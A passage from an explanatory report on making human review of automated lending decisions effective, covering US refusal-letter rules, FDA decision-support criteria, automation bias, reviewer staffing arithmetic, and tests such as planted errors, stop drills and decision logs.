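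The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to state that in the letter, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* supplies sample letters with common reasons, but a lender can't just tick the closest one. A lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead someone with good references from a finance company.

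The rule requires much less in other respects. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the notice doesn't say that the residence was too short. The applicant also has no right to learn what change would have got her the loan. According to the commentary, the lender needn't give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

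#### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary accepts more than one way to select the reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. For the woman who scored 48 on the scorecard, the results might look like this, using invented averages:

| Item | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
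|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 16 | 1 | 22 | 7 |
| Debt payments | 0 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 20 | None | 17 | None |
| Time in job | 8 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Both methods rank debt payments first. If the lender gives two reasons, the second would be time in her job under one method and income under the other. Both letters would be lawful and accurate, but they might lead her to take different steps.

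An opaque model makes this harder, because it doesn't give each factor its own points. The lender would have to use something like Shapley values, which the commentary doesn't mention, and argue that they produce "substantially similar" results. That might well be true, but the lender should have evidence for it, because explanation methods can disagree.

The officer's part in the decision also affects which reasons the letter must give. If the lender refuses an applicant because she failed the credit score, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes the score and a person then refuses her, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and a person decides, the reasons must come from both. The lender in this example has officers review each recommended refusal, so it isn't obvious which rule applies. An officer who refuses an application partly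 for a reason of her own should record that reason, or the letter may leave it out.

#### What has changed since 2025

The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), a guidance document, applied these rules to complex algorithms. It held that a lender couldn't use a model too complicated for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that using the sample forms didn't excuse giving vague reasons. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) said the withdrawal wasn't necessarily final, that guidance is generally non-binding, and that the bureau was reducing its enforcement.

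Regulation B itself still applies, and it has no exception for models that are hard to explain. The CFPB amended it in April 2026, effective 21 July, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The main change was that a lending practice no longer counts as discriminatory under the regulation because of its effects alone. The CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to refusal letters. US lenders therefore still have to give specific and accurate reasons, although they now have less official advice on how to do so with a neural network and probably less chance of a federal investigation if they do it badly.

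### The FDA's test for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach, in which explanation can help exempt a product from the rules for medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria. It can't analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgment without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

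The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the current interpretation. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and patients, list the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), by the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras, gives the remaining recommendation, that the output should show relevant information about the particular patient, including what is unknown, such as the result of a missing blood test. It adds that a complex or proprietary algorithm still needs a description of its basis.

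Much of this is transparency about the system as a whole. A doctor who reads that a model learned from 40,000 patients and performed well in a trial can better judge how far to trust it in general, but she still doesn't know why it recommended a particular drug for her patient. The information about the individual patient comes closer to an explanation. The FDA asks whether the doctor has enough information to reach her own conclusion, but it doesn't ask for Shapley values or any other account of the model's calculation. Similarly, the loan officer can compare a recorded income with a payslip without knowing how the model weighs income.

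The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, whatever information it shows, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts can avoid the device rules, but it remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device. Faruq and Deoras connect this lack of time to automation bias, which they say increases when people have to act urgently.

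The boundary isn't precise. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't say when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer whose program predicts a medical problem within a week has to guess whether that counts or ask the agency.

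Failing the test doesn't ban a product. A sepsis alarm can still reach hospitals as a medical device under FDA oversight. This is sensible, because if the user can't check the advice, someone else has to check the software more thoroughly beforehand. The lender could likewise require stronger evidence that its own systems are accurate for any recommendation an officer can't verify from the file.

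To meet the FDA's criterion, software must be intended to let doctors review the basis of each recommendation. The developer doesn't have to show that doctors actually do this, or that they catch more errors when they do.

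## Staffing human review so that it catches errors

Lawmakers who require human review usually assume that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can review decisions effectively. When they do cite any evidence, they mostly express doubts.

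The lender can't afford to make the same assumption. Its reviewers cost money, and they can add mistakes as well as remove them.

### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A loan officer makes an omission error if the system raises no alert and she therefore never opens a file that contains someone else's payslip. She makes a commission error if she sees a payslip showing 3,200 and still accepts a refusal based on an income of 320.

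Experts make these errors too. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Most testers in Anthropic's coding study also approved a dangerous command.

People also reject good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. So a high override rate doesn't show that review is working. Review can also introduce discrimination that wasn't in the model's output. The lender should compare how often its officers overturn refusals for similar applicants from different groups.

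Green concludes that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Most of the studies he cites support him, though he doesn't pool their results. In one exception, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, so review can work at least sometimes.

### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

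On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers got both outcomes with the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

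| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

These results don't support the inference in *Humanwashing* that improving a model may lead to poorer outcomes, because people working with the AI did worse only in comparison with the AI alone. The people judging hotel reviews were right 14 percentage points more often with the AI's help than without it.

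Most of those experiments predate today's language models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

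AI agents searched for these papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. But the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

The loan officer is poorly placed to improve on the model she reviews, which is right 97% of the time. The 2024 analysis found losses in tasks where people choose between fixed options, as she does. The lender needs what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. To get it, the lender has to find the files that she judges better than the model does.

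### Which files to read

Suppose the lender has four reviewers, and each can spend six hours a day on files. If they read all 2,000, they have 43 seconds for each one, which is enough time to read the recommendation but hardly enough to open the payslip. At eight minutes per file, they can read 180 a day.

A random 180 files would contain only about 5 of the day's 60 errors. The lender can do better by choosing files with warning signs:

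- A recorded figure disagrees with a document.
- The score is close to the cut-off.
- The inputs form an unusual combination, such as a high income and no job.
- A simple scorecard disagrees with the model.

The model's confidence is less useful for finding bad data. If someone mistypes an income as 320, the model will probably recommend refusal with very high confidence.

Suppose these signs flag 180 files that contain 60% of the day's errors, or 36 of 60. If the officers catch half of those errors, they remove 18. If they also overturn 5% of the 144 sound recommendations, they add about 7 errors. The day's total falls from 60 to about 49.

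The table applies the same two rates to other plans. For eight reviewers, the assumption is that the next 180 files contain 12 more errors, because the lender has already picked out the most suspicious files.

| Files read, at eight minutes each | Reviewers needed | Errors in those files | Errors caught | Errors added | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 at random | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 66 |
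| 180 selected | 4 | 36 | 18 | 7 | 49 |
| 360 selected | 8 | 48 | 24 | 16 | 52 |
| All 2,000 | 45 | 60 | 30 | 97 | 127 |

Doubling the staff makes the result slightly worse, and reading everything more than doubles the number of errors. The reason is that most files are sound, so even a small rate of wrong overturns adds up. If *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the share of errors that officers catch, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that they overturn, then reading a file reduces errors on average only if:

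> p × d > (1 − p) × f

If *d* is 50% and *f* is 5%, *p* must be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. An average file has a 3% chance of being wrong, so the officers should leave it alone. A file in the selected pile has a 20% chance, which is above the threshold.

Selection also lowers the model accuracy that the officer has to beat. The model is right on 97% of all files but on only 80% of the selected ones. By these figures, review raises accuracy on the selected files from 80% to 86%. If officers read all 2,000 files, overall accuracy would fall from 97% to about 94%.

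The rates are invented, and real ones would vary between piles. For example, officers may wrongly overturn more recommendations in a pile they know is suspicious. If officers could get the wrong-overturn rate down to 1%, the threshold would fall to about 2%, and even random review would help slightly. The formula also counts all mistakes as equally bad, so a lender that thinks a wrongful refusal does more harm than a bad loan should give wrongful refusals more weight.

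#### Consequences for the requirement sheet

This plan fails the lender's requirement that review catch at least half of all wrong recommendations, because the officers would catch only 18 of 60, or 30%. To catch 30, they would have to find 83% of the 36 errors in the selected pile.

Hiring more people wouldn't solve this without adding other errors. Preventing some of the errors would be cheaper, for example with software that compares each recorded income with the payslip before the model runs. If that isn't enough, the lender should either keep working on detection or lower the threshold openly before launch and record why.

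Under the plan, officers also no longer look at every recommended refusal. If the model recommends 600 refusals a day, spending eight minutes on each would take 80 hours, or 14 reviewers. Refusals that nobody reads are likely to count as solely automated under the GDPR, so even if an exception applies, refused applicants could ask for a person to reconsider. The lender has to add the time for those reviews to the four reviewers' 24 hours.

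### What the officer sees first

An officer may catch more errors if she looks at the case before the model. Some evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but some could also see how the model calculated each price, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom.

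Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's calculation corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed exactly how much the extra bathrooms added. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers kept people from noticing the odd layout.

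The gap disappeared when participants estimated every price before seeing the model. It also disappeared when they got a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and this warning led to bigger corrections overall.

These results are encouraging for the lender but have limits. The participants were laypeople recruited online. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a real warning system would sometimes flag ordinary cases and miss unusual ones. The people who judged first also took part in a separate experiment, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the result.

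Judging first also takes longer. If an officer needs 20 minutes to underwrite an application from scratch, the team can handle 72 files a day instead of 180. As a compromise, she could read the documents and enter the applicant's income, debts and missed payments before the screen shows the model's figures and recommendation. This uses her main advantage, access to the documents, and might fit into eight minutes. None of these studies tested that exact procedure, so the lender would have to try it.

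A loan officer's independence may also fade. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each price just before seeing the model's prediction. The estimates of those who had been using the simplest visible model moved closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen, presumably because they had learned its formula. An officer who has worked with a scorecard for a year may likewise start judging applications by the scorecard's rules. The lender could have underwriters who don't use the scorecard judge some of the same files, and see whether they find different mistakes.

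### Explanations that expose mistakes

People accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation makes the mistake easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

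The drawn path made people less likely to accept a wrong answer in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Large mazes are hard to solve alone, while following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly easy. Giving the path as written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because checking them took too much effort. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

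People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

At the lender, the officer can see at a glance that a recorded income of 320 is wrong when the payslip beside it shows 3,200, just as she could spot a line through a wall. A chart stating that income contributed 9 points and debt 15 is more like the written directions. Even if the chart is faithful, she has nothing to compare it with.

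The comparison is limited in an important way, because every mistake in the maze was visible in the explanation, while many bad loan recommendations show no visible mistake. If the model underrates self-employed applicants, every fact recorded in such an applicant's file may still be correct. The officer needs experience to spot the problem, and a better screen will help her much less.

This may be why the broader evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference to performance. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people who received explanations gained more from AI than people who didn't, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could account for the difference. Both analyses measure overall performance, which can rise just because people accept more of a good model's answers.

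Procedures that force people to think can have a similar problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with such procedures, for example making people wait before they saw an explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Whenever the lender changes the officers' screens, it therefore has to count both the errors officers catch and the sound recommendations they overturn.

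### Hours, training and the right to disagree

At eight minutes a file, each officer reads 45 files a day. About nine of them contain an error, compared with one or two if the files were chosen at random. Officers will probably find it easier to stay alert if they regularly find errors. Dividing the work between officers and software may also help. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The lender could have software check arithmetic and dates, and leave officers the documents that are hard to interpret.

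The lender should also keep the eight minutes per file when 3,000 applications arrive in one day or a reviewer is ill. Managers will be tempted to ask for faster reading, but it is better to read fewer files, starting with the most suspicious.

Training helps, but the lender shouldn't rely on it. According to Green, automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Training is likely to be more useful if officers get feedback on their decisions. Since refusals rarely produce an outcome to learn from, the lender can have a careful underwriter work through some old files in full, give those files to officers as exercises, and then show them the errors they missed and the sound recommendations they overturned.

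A "reject" button gives the officer formal authority, but she also has to be willing to use it. If accepting a recommendation takes one click while rejecting it takes half a page of reasons and a manager's signature, she will tend to accept, by Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning. Requiring her to enter the same facts from the documents for either decision would make the effort more equal.

Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate these requirements. A second opinion could be worthwhile for the lender, because 7 of the 25 recommendations that officers overturn each day were sound. If a second officer restored four of those seven and mistakenly restored one of the 18 wrong recommendations, there would be three fewer errors. The second readings take 200 minutes, and in that time the team could have read 25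 more files and removed one or two errors, so the gain is small but probably real. The second officer should also reread some files in which her colleague agreed with the model, so that officers aren't checked only when they disagree with it.

Officers also need protection when they are wrong. The security analysts in Upol Ehsan's account ignored their system because they could lose their jobs for following bad advice. An officer who fears being blamed for a default may instead accept every refusal. The lender should promise not to punish a reasoned decision that turns out badly, and should base its evaluations of officers, and any bonuses, on their whole record of errors caught and introduced.

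A quota for overrides would be a mistake, because officers would meet it mostly by rejecting sound recommendations. A manager might still want officers to disagree more often, since guidance from European and British regulators treats constant agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green argues that if people must override an algorithm often because nobody trusts it, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

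### Humanwashing

The lender could truthfully advertise that an experienced officer reviews every application, even at 43 seconds per file. *Humanwashing* takes its title from a term, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes a system look safer by mentioning a person without disclosing what that person does or whether it helps.

The person may then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. All three technology companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

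A nominal reviewer can be worse than none. If the lender's risk committee believes that officers will catch the model's mistakes, it may approve a model it would otherwise have rejected. Green calls this a false sense of security. Nominal review also leaves the applicant worse off than if the lender had told her that no one read her file, because she may see less reason to ask for a person to reconsider.

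*Humanwashing* suggests asking what effect the human reviewer has on decisions and whether there is any evidence of it. It is a position paper with no new data, so it can't show how common humanwashing is, and some vague claims about human review are probably careless rather than deceptive. The lender can answer the charge by reporting how many files officers read, how long they spend on each, how many errors they catch and how many they introduce.

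The same figures help assign blame fairly. Under the selected plan, the lender expects officers to miss 18 errors a day in the files they read, and another 24 errors are in files nobody reads. The executive who approved the plan accepted those numbers. An officer who misses her expected share hasn't done anything wrong, but one who approves files without opening them has.

### When to remove the reviewer or the system

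The lender should stop using human reviewers for a type of decision if they still add more errors than they remove after getting better screens, more time and better training. This is most likely when reviewers have only the information the model was given. Human review may also be unnecessary when software checks better, as it did in Anthropic's coding study.

The lender can remove the reviewer and still keep some human control. The head of lending could stop the loan model, and refused applicants should be able to ask for a person to review the decision. A person is more likely to improve on the model in these cases because the applicant can supply facts that weren't in the file.

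Green would decide whether to remove the system by asking how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how far rigorous evaluation shows that the algorithm can be trusted. He would let a trustworthy algorithm make routine decisions mostly alone. If a decision depends heavily on circumstances and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he argues, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and the organisation should add an algorithm only if trials show that it helps them.

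The lender's agent makes both kinds of decision. Moving a due date by three days is routine, so the agent can do it within the ledger's limits. Whether to refuse a customer who asks for a new payment plan after an illness depends much more on her circumstances. If supervisors who review these refusals in full find that 40% are wrong, the lender should take the decision away from the agent and have it only collect the documents for a person to decide.

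Green's default is weak in that he demands evidence for the algorithm but not for the people who would decide without it. If officers working alone make more mistakes than the model, returning every decision to them would add errors. The lender should therefore run the same trial on the model alone, the officers alone and the two together before deciding which to remove.

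## Testing before release and checking in use

The lender's staffing plan assumes that officers catch half of the errors in the files they read and wrongly overturn 5% of the sound recommendations. Those two rates largely determine whether review helps, and the lender can't look them up. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so it is a poor guide to what people catch in a real job.

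Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button, or run an experiment, watching overseers at work and counting what they catch. The checklist is cheap, but a lender could pass it with a button that nobody has time to press. Experiments cost much more and need expertise, and their results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. The lender could use a checklist for the simple things and the six tests below for the rest.

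### Planted errors

The lender takes old applications for which a careful underwriter has worked out the right answer, puts a mistake in each, and mixes them into the officers' normal work. A hidden marker stops any letter from going out. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends regular exercises like this, provided they don't harm anyone or disrupt the officers' work.

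Suppose the officers catch 50 of 100 planted errors. For a detection rate *d* measured on *n* errors, the usual 95% margin is:

> 1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) ÷ n)

If officers catch half of 100 planted errors (*d* = 0.5, *n* = 100), the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors. If the lender wants 95% confidence that officers catch at least half of errors, the officers have to catch at least 59 of the 100.

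A stricter standard of 95% detection with 95% confidence also requires at least 59 errors, and the officers must catch all of them. Officers who catch exactly 95% of errors would catch 59 in a row with a probability of 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so a perfect score is good evidence that their true rate is higher. If the officers miss one, the lender needs a test with 93 errors, and they must catch the other 92.

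The requirement sheet also allows officers to reject at most 1% of sound recommendations. To show with the same confidence that they meet this limit, officers would have to review 299 sound recommendations, about 40 hours of reading, and reject none. At the plan's rate of 5%, they would reject about 15.

The lender should plant the errors among the incoming applications rather than in the officers' pile. The requirement covers all wrong recommendations, and the plan's warning signs miss 40% of them. Errors planted in the officers' pile would bypass the warning signs, so officers would appear to catch 50% of wrong recommendations when the true figure is 30%.

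The mistakes also have to vary, because 100 mistyped incomes test only one skill. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives a subtler example: an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the gap, and an officer who has practised only on typing errors may do the same.

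Officers may read more carefully if they notice many odd files. Planting five errors a day would give the lender its 100 in four weeks, and would raise the share of wrong recommendations among the files officers review only from 20% to about 22%.

How quickly and confidently people check an AI system's work is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an AI agent's work. With a redesigned interface, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

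### Timed stop drills

The requirement sheet already sets a five-minute limit for stopping the loan model. The agent needs a harder drill. Testers don't warn the supervisor before they make the agent send wrong messages to test accounts while it handles its usual evening traffic. She passes if she stops the agent before the first of these messages leaves the outbox, which holds each message for 15 minutes.

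If the lender announces the drill for a quiet afternoon, the supervisor will be watching for the alert, so the drill will time only the software and not the minutes she normally needs to notice an alert and decide what to do. The lender should also look at the slowest drill, because one that took half an hour may not show in the average. Even 20 successes in 20 drills are compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

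Testers also have to check the ledger for customers with no payment plan or with two, because timing the shutdown doesn't show whether the agent stopped in a safe state. They should leave the loan model off for a whole day at least once, since a queue of applications waiting for manual underwriting takes hours to build up.

### Tracing an override

An officer overturns 50 recommendations, and a tester checks each change in the letter, the payment system, the customer's online account, any report to a credit agency, and the data the lender will use to retrain the model. All 50 must be correct in every place. The tester repeats the check a week later, in case an overnight update has restored the old value.

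Testing the same override fifty times would add little to testing it once. AP asks whether reviewers can disregard, complement or correct the data in an algorithm, and the software may handle each of these actions differently. For example, an officer might reject a refusal, add a letter from a new employer, or correct an income from 320 to 3,200.

An override can also affect cases it was not meant for. In October 2026, US regulators fined Bank of America $1.2 billion for failures in monitoring suspicious activity and sanctions. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes one of the faults. When an analyst cleared an alert as a false alarm, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria, so a single mistake could become a permanent rule. The system followed fixed rules and may not have used AI, but a lender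 that retrains a model on its officers' decisions runs a similar risk. The tester should therefore also confirm that overriding the decision on one application does not change the decisions on similar ones.

### Recovery from a bad batch

For the fifth requirement, the lender tests whether a supervisor can reverse individual changes. A faulty update could make hundreds of wrong changes at once, so the lender copies the ledger and uses a script to move 300 due dates in the copy to the wrong day. Over the same period, the lender adds 40 genuine payments and corrections. The team passes if it finds and restores all 300 accounts, cancels any resulting fees, keeps the 40 genuine entries, and finishes before the next collection run.

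The test includes the 40 genuine entries because the quickest repair is to restore the whole ledger to its state before the fault, which would fix every due date but erase those entries. A tester who checked only the due dates would pass that repair.

Nobody should give the team a list of the affected accounts. In a real incident, the team would know of only a few puzzled customers at first, and finding all the affected accounts may take longer than repairing them.

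### Checking explanations against the model

The first requirement says that the three inputs shown to an officer must be the ones that matter most, in at least 95 of 100 sampled refusals. Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 34%, and the screen lists her debt, income and missed payments. The tester replaces one input at a time with a typical applicant's value and runs the model again:

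| Input replaced | New predicted risk | Fall | On the officer's screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 21% | 13 points | Yes |
| Postcode | 24% | 10 points | No |
| Income | 26% | 8 points | Yes |
| Missed payments | 31% | 3 points | Yes |

This explanation fails, because postcode mattered more than two of the listed inputs.

Changing one input at a time can miss causes that are each enough to produce the decision. If an applicant's income and debt would each have led to a refusal alone, replacing only one would not change the decision, and the tester might conclude that neither mattered. The tester should also change inputs in pairs, which for 20 inputs means 190 more runs per application but is easy to automate.

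A system can also pass or fail because of which cases happen to be sampled. One that gets 95% of its explanations right will fail the test nearly four times in ten, while one that gets 90% right will pass about 6% of the time. If the lender quietly reran the test on new samples until the system passed, the worse system would have a 45% chance of passing within ten attempts. The lender should record every attempt and fix something before trying again.

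### Putting an explanation to use

In the last test, which covers the sixth requirement, outside readers check refusal letters against the applicants' documents for a planted mistake. If 40 of 50 readers find it, the result just meets the 80% pass mark, with a margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points.

Readers who know they are looking for a mistake will probably do better than a real applicant. The lender should ask them a more natural question, such as what they would do next, and include letters with no mistake to identify readers who object to everything. Another group should get the documents and a refusal with no explanation. If 70% of that group spot the wrong fact, the explanation has helped only one reader in ten.

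### What to log

The six tests don't cover everything an agent might do later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long sequences of actions is also much more expensive than testing single answers. The paper concludes that people have to supervise agents while they run. The lender's limits and approvals reduce how much its supervisor has to watch, but she still needs a record of what happened.

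For each recommendation or change, the lender should log:

- the version of the system, the inputs it received and what it produced
- what the reviewer saw, when she opened the case, and which documents she looked at
- what she decided, why, and when her decision took effect
- who had the authority to stop the action, when they could first see it, and when it became too late

Ordinary logs often leave out the last item. Suppose the log has the same entries for three evenings: the agent put a message in the outbox at 20:14, its permissions allowed this, and the message left at 20:29. On Monday a supervisor was on duty throughout. On Tuesday she logged on at 20:22, which left her seven of the ten minutes she needs to intervene. On Wednesday nobody was there. Nobody can tell from the entries on which evening a person could have intervened.

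*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) turns this into a general criterion. A record can settle a factual question about an event only if it classifies the events in the terms of the question, for example by marking a person as an authorised supervisor, and includes the relation on which the answer depends. Here, that relation is whether she held that authority and had enough time before the message was sent. Protecting a log against tampering shows that nobody altered the entries, but doesn't supply the missing facts.

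The argument is almost purely logical and hard to dispute. How often it matters is less clear, since many companies could reconstruct the facts from staff rotas and login records. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but the July 2026 report includes no results. Janssen claims only that these details are necessary. A complete record could still be false, and an accurate one might show that a supervisor had 15 minutes to act but not whether she was paying attention.

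### What a 1% override rate means

EDPS suggests override frequency as one measure of oversight, but the number is ambiguous. If officers overturn 10 of 1,000 recommendations, the model may have made 10 mistakes, all of which they caught. Or it may have made 200 mistakes, and they missed 190. In the symbols of the staffing formula (*p* for the model's error rate, *d* for errors caught and *f* for sound recommendations overturned):

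> override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

One number can't determine three unknowns. The lender can estimate *d* from planted errors. To estimate the other two, it needs a careful underwriter to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the officer's decision.

| | Good model, careful officers | Poor model, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
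| Overturned | 10 | 10 |
| Planted errors caught, of 100 | Nearly all | About 5 |
| Errors found on re-reading 300 accepted files | About none | About 58 |

The underwriter should also reread the 10 files that officers overturned. If the recommendations in them were sound, the officers have only added errors.

She will miss some errors herself, and the overlap between her findings and the officers' gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose the officers find 12 errors in a set of files, she finds 20 in the same set, and 8 are on both lists. The officers found 8 of her 20, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. The true number is probably higher, because the same errors tend to be hard for everyone to find.

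The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. For the lender, that would be 200 applications a day, which would take 67 hours to review at 20 minutes each. A sample's precision depends mainly on the number of cases in it, so 300 a month would be enough for most purposes. The advice to include both positive and negative outcomes is more useful, as a British investigation shows.

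#### Findings from live systems

*Recruitment Rewired* (Carter, 2026) reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked at automated hiring tools in use at more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most employers thought their managers made the decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject the candidates.

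Such a manager could have a respectable override rate even if they only overrode the system to reject "green" candidates. Similarly, the lender's 10 overturned recommendations might all have been approvals. The lender should calculate separate override rates for approvals and refusals, and plant errors in both.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. In Queensland, an AI system checks photographs of drivers for mobile phones and unfastened seatbelts. In 2024 it made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports about 114,000 fines, or roughly 4 for every 100 reviews.

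The EDPS warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a flawed design and shouldn't be in use. That seems too strict for the cameras, which are meant to discard photographs that almost certainly show nothing. The auditors say sending more cases to people allows more checking while the AI improves. But reviewers who see only the flagged photographs can't tell how many offences the AI missed.

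The transport department holds weekly audits and quarterly performance reviews, but the auditors concluded that it still needed to assess how complete and effective its safeguards were, including human review. The ICO similarly found that employers couldn't consistently show how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. Neither finding includes the share of errors that reviewers catch, which a planted-error test would have measured.

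### Updates and complaints

Langer and colleagues do not specify how often organisations should repeat their tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger them. But the EDPS says an organisation should re-evaluate its oversight whenever the system changes, because what reviewers learned about the old version may no longer apply.

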